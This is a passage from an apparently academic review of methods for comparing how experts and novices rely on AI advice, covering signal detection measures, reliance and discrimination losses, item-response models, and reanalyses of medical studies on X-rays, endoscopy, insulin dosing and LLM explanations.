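Liu compared lay people judging art with professionals judging skin conditions. The published averages give a *d′* close to zero in both groups (−0.08 and −0.24, respectively). Their thresholds differ much more, with a *c* of 0.47 for the lay people and 1.16 for the professionals.

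In five datasets, Berger and colleagues compared people with low, middling and high unaided accuracy, and found no systematic differences between low and high performers in discrimination or bias. They see this as a sign that people do not adapt their use of advice to their own ability, since low performers should follow it more readily. In signal detection theory, the threshold that gives the most right answers is

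*best c = ln(wrong advice ÷ right advice) ÷ d′*

where both quantities count only disagreements. When novices in the example disagree with the AI, it is right 40 times in 50, so their best *c* is −1.78. At that threshold they would follow 98% of the right advice and 92% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy would be 80.2% instead of 71%. Experts disagree with an AI that is right 16 times in 32, so their best *c* is 0, and their actual threshold costs them almost nothing. The two groups behave alike, but only the experts' behaviour is close to the best they could do with the judgement they have.

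### Where signal detection goes wrong

Equal discrimination scores mean equal behaviour only if the two groups' cases are equally difficult. In an earlier example, experts and novices responded identically to every item, but the experts' mistakes were on hard items, so their RAIR was 40% and the novices' was 70%. If both groups had an RSR of 70%, *d′* would be 0.27 for the experts and 1.05 for the novices. A low *d′* can therefore result either from judging advice badly or from receiving advice that is hard to judge.

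The size of a difference also depends on the bell curves the theory assumes. Hit and false-alarm rates of 60% and 30% give a *d′* of 0.78, while rates of 95% and 65%, also 30 percentage points apart, give 1.26. Two groups with different thresholds can therefore be equal on the percentage-point difference but not on *d′*, or the reverse.

A rate of 0% or 100% makes *d′* infinite, which happens often when people have few cases. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction affects people with few cases the most. Someone who rejects all the wrong advice gets a false-alarm rate of 17% with two at-risk cases and 6% with eight. If the hit rate is the same,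 the two *d′* scores differ by 0.63. Some researchers instead use *A′*, which does not need *z* and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Both groups in the example score 0.73.

For concurrent studies, Berger and colleagues estimate the rates from a separate group that works without AI. If 40% of the unaided group and 30% of the aided group disagree with the AI's right answer on an item, Berger and colleagues infer that a quarter of those who would have disagreed followed the advice. This works for averages, but chance differences between the groups can produce rates below 0% or above 100%. Berger and colleagues set these rates to zero, which can distort the averages.

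The meaning of *d′* also depends on what counts as a signal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, in one of five conditions that included no AI, a recommendation, and a recommendation with an explanation. The paper uses the same formulas for *d′* and *c*, but if a hit is a theme correctly reported, *d′* measures skill at the task rather than skill at judging advice. If *d′* were calculated that way in the example, and people were equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, the AI would raise novices' *d′* by 1.11 and experts' by 0.37. This would bring back the baseline problem that *d′* is supposed to remove.

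### Comparing people with a perfect chooser

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same two answers to choose from. The comparison has four steps:

1. The **baseline** is the accuracy of the best fixed policy, which is either always using the person's answer or always using the AI's.
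2. The **benchmark** is the accuracy of someone who makes the best possible choice between the two answers on each item. The benchmark minus the baseline is the possible improvement.
3. The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. An ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI equally often sets a second, lower benchmark. The distance between the two benchmarks is the **reliance loss**, the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely.
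4. The distance from the second benchmark to the person's actual accuracy is the **discrimination loss**, the cost of following the AI on the wrong items.

Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible improvement. The table gives the results for the example, using a perfect chooser who is right whenever either answer is right.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 80% |
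| Benchmark | 90% | 96% |
| Possible improvement | 10 points | 16 points |
| Reliance level | 54% | 45% |
| Benchmark at that reliance level | 77% | 94.4% |
| Actual accuracy | 71% | 84.8% |
| Reliance loss | 130% | 10% |
| Discrimination loss | 60% | 60% |
| Possible improvement recovered | −90% | 30% |

Novices switch to the AI's answer on 27 of every 100 items. The best they could do with 27 switches is correct a mistake each time, which would bring their accuracy to 77%. Their actual accuracy is 71% because three of the switches replace a right answer with a wrong one.

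Although both groups have the same RAIR and RSR, experts recover 30% of the possible improvement, while novices end nine points below the baseline. Most of this contrast comes from the baseline. Novices improve by 21 points but would have to improve by 30 to match the AI, so none of their improvement counts. Discounting it is reasonable for an organisation that could use the AI alone, but misleading for a researcher who wants to know which group responds better to advice, because the adjustment replaces an apparent advantage for novices with an apparent advantage for experts.

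The separate losses are more informative. Discrimination loss is 60% in both groups, so the groups differ only in reliance loss. The novices' main problem is that they follow the AI too rarely. But the discrimination losses are equal only because of the numbers in this example. An expert who is right on 90% of items, with the same RAIR and RSR, would have a discrimination loss of 80%. The loss from poor discrimination is 6 percentage points for the novices and 9.6 for the experts who are right on 80% of items.

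### How realistic the benchmark is

Nobody could reach the perfect chooser's score without knowing the right answers. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker knows only how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible about the item. When every item is a different text, researchers cannot observe those probabilities directly. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on this decision-maker's score by treating the outcomes in the data as if they were predictable, and a lower limit by sorting similar items into groups and finding the best choice for each group.

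Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 hotel reviews. The AI is right on 24 of the 30 short ones and three of the ten long ones. Always following the AI gives 27 right answers, following it only on short reviews gives 31, and choosing correctly every time gives 40. Someone who gets 29 right does better than always following the AI by two answers, which is half the gain from following it only on short reviews but only 15% of the gain from choosing correctly every time.

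Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the law-school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. That experiment compared four conditions: no explanation, an explanation of the AI's top answer, explanations of its top two answers, and a system that switched between explaining one and two. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance had kept the explanations from helping.

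The reanalysis confirmed that people beat the baseline in every condition, but they recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers focus on explanations that help people see when the AI is likely to fail, and worry less about how much people trust it overall.

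The suggestion is sensible, but the experiment matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which made this result likely. In a yes/no task with equal accuracies, someone who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the AI has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 100%. The main analysis also used the upper limit, which counts failing to foresee what no one could have foreseen as poor discrimination, although Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with the lower limit.

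They found a very different pattern in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Even choosing ideally between the two answers would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone. Whatever effect the explanations have, an experiment with novices and a very accurate AI will usually look like this one, and an experiment with experts will usually look more like the one on law-school questions.

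### Models with person and item effects

The methods so far start from group averages. A mixed model uses each answer separately and estimates how much the person and the item contributed to it. A typical model for an experiment on explanations is

*log-odds of a right answer = average + expertise + explanation + (expertise × explanation) + person + item*

The person term is higher for people who do better than others in their group, and the item term is higher for easier items. The model treats both as draws from a bell curve, which pulls its estimate for someone who answered only a few items towards the average. Without these terms, the model would treat twenty answers from one person as if they came from twenty different people, and its confidence intervals would be too narrow. The multiplied term measures moderation by expertise.

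These terms do not remove the effect of baseline accuracy. In the example, AI raises the novices' log-odds from 0 to 0.90 and the experts' from 1.39 to 1.72. In a mixed model that compares AI with no AI, the estimated benefit would therefore be 0.56 larger for novices, and with enough data this difference would be highly significant.

Researchers who want to compare behaviour need to model a different outcome. They can take only the items on which the person at first disagreed with the AI, and model whether the person then followed it:

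*log-odds of following = average + AI is right + expertise + (AI is right × expertise) + person + item*

In the example, advice being right raises the log-odds of following it by 1.25 in both groups, so the interaction term is correctly zero. If researchers use the *z* scale instead of log-odds, the term for "AI is right" becomes *d′*. To test whether an explanation improves experts' discrimination more than novices', they would multiply three variables: whether the AI is right, whether an explanation is shown, and whether the person is an expert. This three-way term takes even more data to estimate than a two-way interaction.

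The item terms also help when experts and novices make mistakes on different items. But for items that only one group gets wrong, the analyst has to assume that each item is equally hard for both groups.

Some researchers include a separate measure of skill in their statistical model. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), 66 people solved two puzzles alone and then five with different kinds of assistance. The model includes each person's average score on the two solo puzzles, the difficulty of each puzzle, and a person term. This adjusts for initial skill, but two puzzles give a very rough measure of it. The model also assumes that assistance helps skilled and unskilled people equally. To test that assumption, researchers have to add an interaction between the baseline score and the kind of assistance.

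### Ability alone and ability with AI

Item response models come from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who may have answered different questions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that these models account for the link between answers that share a person or an item by estimating hidden traits, such as a student's ability or a task's difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer are the person's ability minus the item's difficulty.

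Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. In simplified form:

*alone: log-odds of a right answer = solo ability − difficulty*

*with AI: log-odds of a right answer = ability with AI − difficulty*

They applied their model to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with high solo ability did best overall, and those with low solo ability improved most.

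The two groups in the example would produce the same pattern that Riedl and Weidmann found. If every item has a difficulty of zero, novices have a solo ability of 0 and an ability with AI of 0.90, while experts have 1.39 and 1.72. Experts have the higher ability with AI and novices improve more, although both groups treat advice in the same way. The pattern therefore does not show that high-ability and low-ability people worked with the AI differently.

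They also conclude that the two abilities are distinct. In support, Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the model with separate abilities fitted better by 50.9 units of predictive accuracy (standard error 10.2). Identical behaviour could account for some of this better fit, because it narrows the gap between experts and novices from 1.39 to 0.82. A model with one fixed ability per person would miss that change.

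A better reason to believe in a separate ability is that people who were better at inferring what others know and think (theory of mind) did better with the AI but not alone. Riedl and Rosas estimate that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the AI, although the interval around that estimate is wide (−0.84 to 0.70).

People also improved on problems that the AI could not solve by itself. RAIR leaves out this improvement because it counts only cases in which the AI is right. An item response model includes it, so it is better suited to conversations with a chatbot, where a partly wrong reply can still help someone find the answer. But the model measures only how well people do with the AI, not whether they checked the AI's reasoning, copied its answers or thought again.

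Baseline accuracy can also affect results broken down by item difficulty. Riedl and Rosas report that people answered wrongly alone but correctly with the AI on 17–19% of the easiest items and 31–38% of the hardest. They interpret this as a sign that people and the AI share less knowledge on harder items, but the difference could also arise because people make more mistakes on those items. If people were wrong on 30% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and corrected 60% of their mistakes on both, they would switch to the right answer on 18% of easy items and 36% of hard ones.

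### Measures of influence

Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how far an AI changes people's decisions, and whether it does so for the better by more than chance would produce. They propose two main measures. The first, the influence index, is the increase in agreement with the AI after people see its advice:

*influence index = chance-corrected agreement of final answers with the AI − chance-corrected agreement of first answers with the AI*

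Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two sets of answers match no more often than unrelated answers would, and 1 when they match perfectly. If half of the right answers are "yes" and errors are equally common on "yes" and "no" items, the index in the example is 0.54 for novices and 0.29 for experts. Novices score almost twice as high because they disagree with the AI more often and so have more answers to change, an effect of baseline accuracy that the correction for chance does not remove.

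The second measure starts from an appropriate reliance score, the share of all trials in which the person responded well to the advice. These trials include correctable cases that the person corrected, at-risk cases in which they kept the right answer, and cases in which they found the right answer even though their first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. When the person and the AI agree throughout, a trial counts only if the person's confidence moves in the right direction, as described earlier.

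The confidence rule strongly affects the comparison between groups. The table shows the example's score under three assumptions about what happens to people's confidence when the AI agrees with them.

| Confidence when the AI agrees | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 31% | 21% |
| Rises half of the time and falls half of the time | 56% | 55% |
| Always rises | 71% | 85% |

Either group can score higher, even though both respond to disagreement in the same way. If agreement always makes people more confident, which seems closest to ordinary behaviour, the score is their final accuracy.

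Campagner and colleagues then correct this score for chance, and call the result appropriate influence:

*appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) ÷ (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)*

The expected value assumes that the person's decisions are unrelated to the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 matches chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The radiologists in the knee MRI study had an appropriate reliance of 28% and an appropriate influence of −0.59, which implies that chance would have produced an appropriate reliance of about 55%.

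The radiologists and the AI were each right on about 80% of scans, so on most scans both were right. When a radiologist was already sure of a correct diagnosis and stayed exactly as sure, the measure counted this as a failure of appropriate reliance, so such a low score does not mean that the radiologists would have done better by tossing a coin.

### Influence by user group

The table gives the results by professional experience for the four studies. Sub-specialists are more specialised than specialists.

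| Study and support | Group | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG), AI's answer | Novices | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| | Experts | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Heart traces, written explanation | Novices | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| | Experts | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Knee MRI, AI's answer | Specialists | 0.12 | −0.57 |
| | Sub-specialists | 0.04 | −0.62 |
| Knee MRI, answer with heatmap | Specialists | 0.15 | −0.55 |
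| | Sub-specialists | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Spinal X-rays, answer with heatmap | Residents | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| | Specialists | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| | Sub-specialists | 0.22 | −0.41 |
| Endoscopy videos, AI's answer | Trainees | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| | Specialists | 0.13 | −0.05 |

In every study, the least experienced group has the highest influence index or ties for it. Their lower baselines could entirely explain this, as in the example. Appropriate influence is also highest for the least experienced group in the heart-trace and X-ray studies, and Campagner and colleagues suggest that in the X-ray study appropriate reliance falls as expertise rises. But that study had only seven orthopaedists, split into three groups.

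The endoscopy study is much larger, with 274 participants, and its trainees and specialists have the same appropriate influence. Converting the published odds ratios into approximate rates gives a *d′* of about 0.5 for both groups, with trainees slightly more willing to follow the AI. This is the best evidence on expertise in the four studies, and it suggests similar judgement in both groups.

Campagner and colleagues call many of the smaller differences significant because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Some of those intervals are implausibly narrow. In the X-ray study, for example, residents' appropriate reliance is 53%, with an interval from 52% to 54%. All seven participants together made only 84 decisions, and even 84 independent decisions would give an interval of about 11 points on either side.

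They also conclude that explanations made reliance worse in the heart-trace and MRI studies. In the heart-trace study, participants saw the explanation after they had already responded to the AI's answer, so they had fewer changes left to make. A cardiologist had also deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant. In the MRI study, appropriate influence was slightly better with heatmaps in both experience groups. It was clearly worse only among radiologists with low confidence, falling from 0.07 to −0.39.

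### What a study should report

Different questions about experts and novices require different adjusted scores, so studies should report the numbers readers need to calculate them. Most of these numbers fit in one table of counts for each condition. The table below shows how this would look for the example, with 1,000 decisions per group.

| First answer → AI's answer → final answer | Novices | Experts |
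|---|---|---|
| Right → right → right | 400 | 640 |
| Right → right → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right → right | 240 | 96 |
| Wrong → right → wrong | 160 | 64 |
| Right → wrong → right | 70 | 112 |
| Right → wrong → wrong | 30 | 48 |
| Wrong → wrong → right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | 100 | 40 |

These counts let a reader calculate both baselines, the AI's accuracy, the gain, RAIR, RSR, *d′*, *c* and the losses relative to a perfect chooser. If the task has more than two options, the table must also separate cases where the person and the AI gave different wrong answers. A concurrent study cannot fill in the table, but it can report accuracy with and without AI separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong.

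Studies should also report:

- **How the researchers defined experts**, and each group's unaided accuracy on the study's own items.
- **The AI's accuracy on the same items.** In the newer of the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, whether the person or the AI was better alone was the strongest predictor of whether AI helped (*p* = 0.007), but they could test this only in experiments that had measured the AI alone.
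- **How the researchers chose the items**, and how many different items the AI got wrong.
- **How many people each average includes**, how many correctable and at-risk cases they had, and what the researchers did with people who had none.
- **The difference between the groups' explanation effects**, with a confidence interval, in percentage points and in log-odds, and separately for right and wrong advice.
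- **The baseline and benchmark** behind any adjusted score, with the unadjusted figures beside it.
- **The individual answers**, with anonymous codes for people and items. Other researchers need these to fit models with person and item effects, and Guo and colleagues could separate reliance loss from discrimination loss in three published experiments only because the original researchers gave them the data.

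## Findings from doctors shown explained AI advice

Most comparisons of real experts with less expert people come from medicine, where researchers can recruit both specialists and doctors who do the same task less often. Few of these studies report RAIR and RSR, but some publish counts or averages that let readers work out how each group used the advice.

### What 45 studies add up to

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. They rejected 222 studies as too small at the last stage of screening, so the 45 they kept are among the larger ones. The table shows how many of the 45 reached each conclusion about expertise and explanations.

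| Question | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Whose performance does AI improve more? | 17 | Similar for both: 9; non-experts: 6; experts: 2 |
| Do experts accept AI advice less often? | 11 | Less often: 4; no clear relationship: 7 |
| Do experts trust AI less or find it less helpful? | 5 | Yes: 4; no relationship: 1 |
| Do explanations improve performance? | 13 | Yes: 5; no effect: 6; worse: 2 |

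Errors in the studies carry over into a count like this. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* is one of the two studies counted as showing a larger benefit for experts, but the juniors' gain was slightly larger. The nine "similar" results are also weaker than they look, because the median study had 86 participants, far too few to detect a modest difference between two groups. Most of the nine probably failed to find a difference without ruling one out.

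Studies usually measured performance by accuracy (26 studies). Those that examined what clinicians did with the advice mostly measured agreement with the AI (eight), how often clinicians changed their answers (five) or weight of advice (two). Accuracy gains and agreement both depend on baseline accuracy, so most of these studies cannot show whether experts and non-experts treated the advice differently. Accuracy can also miss ways that AI helps experts. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that experienced readers more often benefit by spotting subtle injuries, disagreeing less with one another and sometimes reading faster.

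Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly predicts how readily clinicians accept advice. They consider experts' reluctance broadly sensible, since experts have the least to gain. The trust ratings fit this account, but seven of the 11 studies of behaviour don't. The four that do may be better evidence than the count suggests, at least where they measured agreement, because the gap in baselines alone would raise experts' agreement.

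The review cites two studies in which clinicians accepted more correct advice when it came with an explanation, and three in which explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong. It cites the experiments by Senoner and colleagues for both findings, as one would expect of explanations that partly just persuade.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) varied the explanation and recruited two groups of doctors. The experts were 106 radiologists, and the non-specialists were 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

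Each doctor diagnosed eight patients and saw written findings and a suggested diagnosis from the start. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A label attributed the advice to an AI or to an experienced radiologist, although human experts had prepared all of it. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray had nothing for arrows to point at and a technical fault hid the arrows on another.

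The arrows raised the non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66 points (*p* = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 (*p* = 0.120). The paper's title and conclusions rest on this contrast, but its statistical model has no term for the interaction between arrows and expertise. The two *p*-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points. The difference between the gains is therefore 2.3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, which could easily be chance. (Senoner and colleagues report that their heatmap's effect on radiologists remained after they controlled for years of experience, but that isn't a test of moderation either.)

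The doctors made every diagnosis with advice, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups without it is unknown. When the advice was labelled as AI and included arrows, non-specialists were right 86.8% of the time and radiologists 94.6%. If their accuracies without arrows were about 80% and 90%, as the published averages roughly suggest, the arrows removed 28% of the non-specialists' errors and 34% of the radiologists', so radiologists gained more by that measure. Gaube and colleagues also suspect a ceiling effect, because the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably on the hardest case.

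A deeper problem is that the advice was always right. Doctors answered by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggested diagnosis, so their accuracy was the share of advice they accepted. The result therefore can't show whether the arrows helped doctors see the disease or only made the advice look more authoritative.

The gains are also averages over advice labeled as coming from a radiologist and advice labeled as coming from an AI. In the statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 with the radiologist label, but by only about 1.3 with the AI label. This difference is not significant (*p* = 0.139), but much of the evidence for explainable AI advice comes from doctors who believed the advice came from a colleague.

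### The same X-rays with some wrong advice

An earlier experiment with the same materials included wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 non-specialists six cases with correct advice and two with wrong advice. They again varied the label on the advice but did not show anyone arrows, so the study compares experts with non-specialists but does not test an explanation.

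Radiologists were 40.10 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and non-specialists were 37.53 points more accurate. Each doctor saw two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 27.5% got both cases wrong and 28.3% got both right. Among non-specialists, 41.7% got both wrong and 17.3% got both right. The rest must have got one of the two right, so we can estimate each group's average accuracy on these cases.

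| | Radiologists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Difference in acceptance | 41 points | 13 points |

Radiologists were much better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, and Jackson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that experts are less likely to follow incorrect advice. But radiologists are also better at reading X-rays, and without unaided answers we can't tell how many of each group's mistakes came from following the advice.

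A simple model assumes that doctors accept the advice without question on a fixed share of cases and otherwise rely on their own diagnosis. The difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice then equals that share, which is 40% for radiologists and 38% for non-specialists. To match the rest of the results, radiologists' own diagnoses would have to be right 84% of the time and non-specialists' 60%. In this model, both groups defer at almost the same rate, and radiologists resist wrong advice more often entirely because of their skill. The real process is surely more complicated, but the data don't require any difference in how readily experts and non-specialists defer.

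Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who failed on both wrong-advice cases "susceptible" and suggest investigating why they are. Each doctor saw only two such cases, so most of this group is due to luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, about 25% would accept both, and 27.5% did. A similar calculation for non-specialists gives 39%, and 41.7% accepted both.

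The scoring can also overstate doctors' accuracy when the advice was wrong, because the researchers counted any rejection of it as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was wrong too.

One difference between experts and novices remains. When advice was labelled as coming from AI, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, while non-specialists rated it only 0.40 points lower. The difference between these effects is about 3.5 times its standard error. Radiologists were better at noticing poor advice, although that too may simply reflect their ability to read the X-ray. They also rated advice lower when it had the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

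### When the AI's stated confidence is low

Jackson and colleagues report in their review that, in one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. That study used the same eight X-ray cases, this time with 132 radiologists and 88 non-specialists, and its result is narrower than the review's wording suggests.

One group of doctors saw boxes drawn around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and the other saw the X-ray beside a typical image of the suggested disease. The screen also showed a confidence level between 65% and 94%. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so "benefiting from an explanation" here means doing better with boxes than with the comparison image.

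When the advice was right and its stated confidence was low, radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were about three times as high with boxes. At high confidence, boxes gave them no significant advantage. For non-specialists, the odds were about five times as high with boxes at high confidence, with no difference at low confidence. Unlike the study of arrows, this one tested whether the pattern differed between the groups, and the interaction was significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.04).

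So the expertise effect remains as a difference in which right advice doctors accepted. We can't tell whether this reflects better judgement, because the result covers only right advice, where accepting more is always better, and the doctors didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The researchers also drew tighter boxes when the stated confidence was high, so the precision of the boxes may explain part of the effect of confidence.

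Across all 220 doctors, boxes raised accuracy from 85.3% to 92.8% when the advice was right and lowered it from 26.1% to 23.6% when it was wrong. The effect of the boxes depended significantly on whether the advice was right. This interaction could reflect good judgement, but it would also appear if the boxes simply persuaded doctors to follow the advice. The fall with wrong advice was not significant, so the boxes may have done more than persuade. Doctors also followed both right and wrong advice faster when they saw boxes.

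### Endoscopists who changed their minds

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists to watch videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judge whether abnormal growth was present. The endoscopists then reviewed the videos with an AI that marked suspicious areas with a heatmap. The researchers recorded answers before and after the advice, so RAIR and RSR can be calculated. Everyone with AI support had the heatmap, so the study compares experts with non-experts but cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rest of the AI's advice.

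The paper reports each kind of decision as a share of all 1,034 decisions made by both groups. In 10.9% of them, a non-expert stayed wrong despite correct advice, and in 4.0%, an expert did. Non-experts made almost three times as many decisions as experts, so the rate within each group was roughly similar.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 752 | 282 |
| First answers right | 67.7% | 71.3% |
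| Final answers right | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Correctable cases corrected (RAIR) | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| At-risk cases kept right (RSR) | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Right answers dropped although the AI agreed | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |

The AI was right on 85% of the cases in both groups, so neither group came close to complementarity. Non-experts gained 7.0 points and experts gained 2.5, although the experts had started less than four points ahead.

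Baseline accuracy explains only a small part of the non-experts' larger gain. If both groups had responded to each kind of case at the same pooled rates, non-experts would have gained about 1.4 points more than experts because they had more mistakes to correct. The remaining three points come from differences in behaviour, mainly the experts' lower RAIR. The 10-point difference in RAIR has a standard error of about 7 points if every decision is independent. The true uncertainty is larger because a handful of people made all the experts' decisions.

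Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was right, and that non-experts were significantly more likely to change a wrong answer to a right one (both *p* = 0.042). They see this as a sign that experts are averse to algorithms.

The *p*-value fits a comparison of the share of changed answers that were changed for the worse. When the AI was right, experts changed their minds 21 times, five of them for the worse, while non-experts changed 76 times, six of them for the worse. Comparing 5 in 21 with 6 in 76 gives *p* = 0.042. This also explains why the two claims share a *p*-value, since they state the same comparison in opposite directions. As a share of all cases in which the doctor and the AI both started out right, changes for the worse were 2.7% for experts and 1.3% for non-experts, and the difference is not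 significant (*p* about 0.2). The doctors who made these changes were abandoning an answer that the AI supported, so they may have had ordinary second thoughts rather than been reacting to the AI.

The paper lists four experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts exactly fit six experts and 16 non-experts with 47 videos each, so it is unclear who the experts were.

Other experts have switched even less. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), studied twelve radiographers who report on X-rays. They saw each image first, then a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis, and almost never said that the AI would have changed their mind. When an X-ray was abnormal, they disagreed with the heatmap's location 46% of the time. The study can't show whether this was stubbornness or good sense, because it had no novices and defined the right diagnosis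 as the one most of the radiographers chose. The AI was therefore counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority, even if its diagnosis was correct.

### Studies from 2026 that vary both

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes the three conditions needed to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with both that dose and the ten factors that had most influenced it. The study measured how far the clinicians' doses were, on average, from those chosen by a panel of specialists.

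| | Average error | Within 20% of the panel's dose, adjusted in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | not stated |
| AI's dose | 1.01 units | 81.9% |
| AI's dose with explanation | 0.89 units | 84.8% |

The improvement from the explanation was not significant. The paper still concludes that less experienced clinicians benefited more from the explained system, because accuracy improved significantly among juniors but not among seniors. It reports no test of the difference between the two groups, and any benefit relative to working without AI includes the effect of seeing the AI's dose. Every clinician also saw the same patients in each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart, so practice may account for part of the gain.

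A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether experts check the reasoning. For ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's recommended dose but shuffled the explanations so that they contradicted medical knowledge. The apparent benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, most for junior doctors, and the researchers concluded that juniors are more vulnerable to bad explanations.

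The result could mean the opposite, because the benefit score combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A junior who noticed that the reasons made no sense, lost confidence and moved away from the recommended dose would count as harmed, even though a careful person should respond that way. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately for each group would help distinguish the two explanations, although with four people per group neither would be certain.

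*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. The researchers asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases in their own words. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

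Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (*p* = 0.040). But the AI was right on 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so better advice could account for several of those 7.2 points. The advantage remained in a model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right (*p* = 0.016). It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three versions of the AI's advice were equally right or wrong, although they point out that this also removes cases where the AI's help mattered most.

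Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. But they also measured how often radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's, and those figures support this belief only when the reasoning is compared with the list.

| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
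| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw only its diagnosis. They were also no less likely to match a correct AI diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong. These rates come from different cases and include diagnoses the radiologists would have reached alone, but they are little evidence that any of them checked the reasoning.

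The researchers split the participants at 12 years of experience, and the reasoning group tended to do best among both the less and the more experienced. They also looked at specialists on cases from their own field. Specialists who saw the reasoning were 13.0 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and those who saw the plain diagnosis were 7.9 points more accurate. The difference of about five points is close to the effect in the whole sample, so specialists do not seem to benefit much less from the reasoning than other radiologists do.

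However, the specialists' figures cover only matching cases, while the general radiologists' figures cover all 20, so the two are not directly comparable. Splitting the radiologists by experience avoids that problem but leaves about a dozen people in each cell. An estimate of how much the effect of the reasoning differs between more and less experienced radiologists would have a margin of error of about 14 points, twice the size of the effect.

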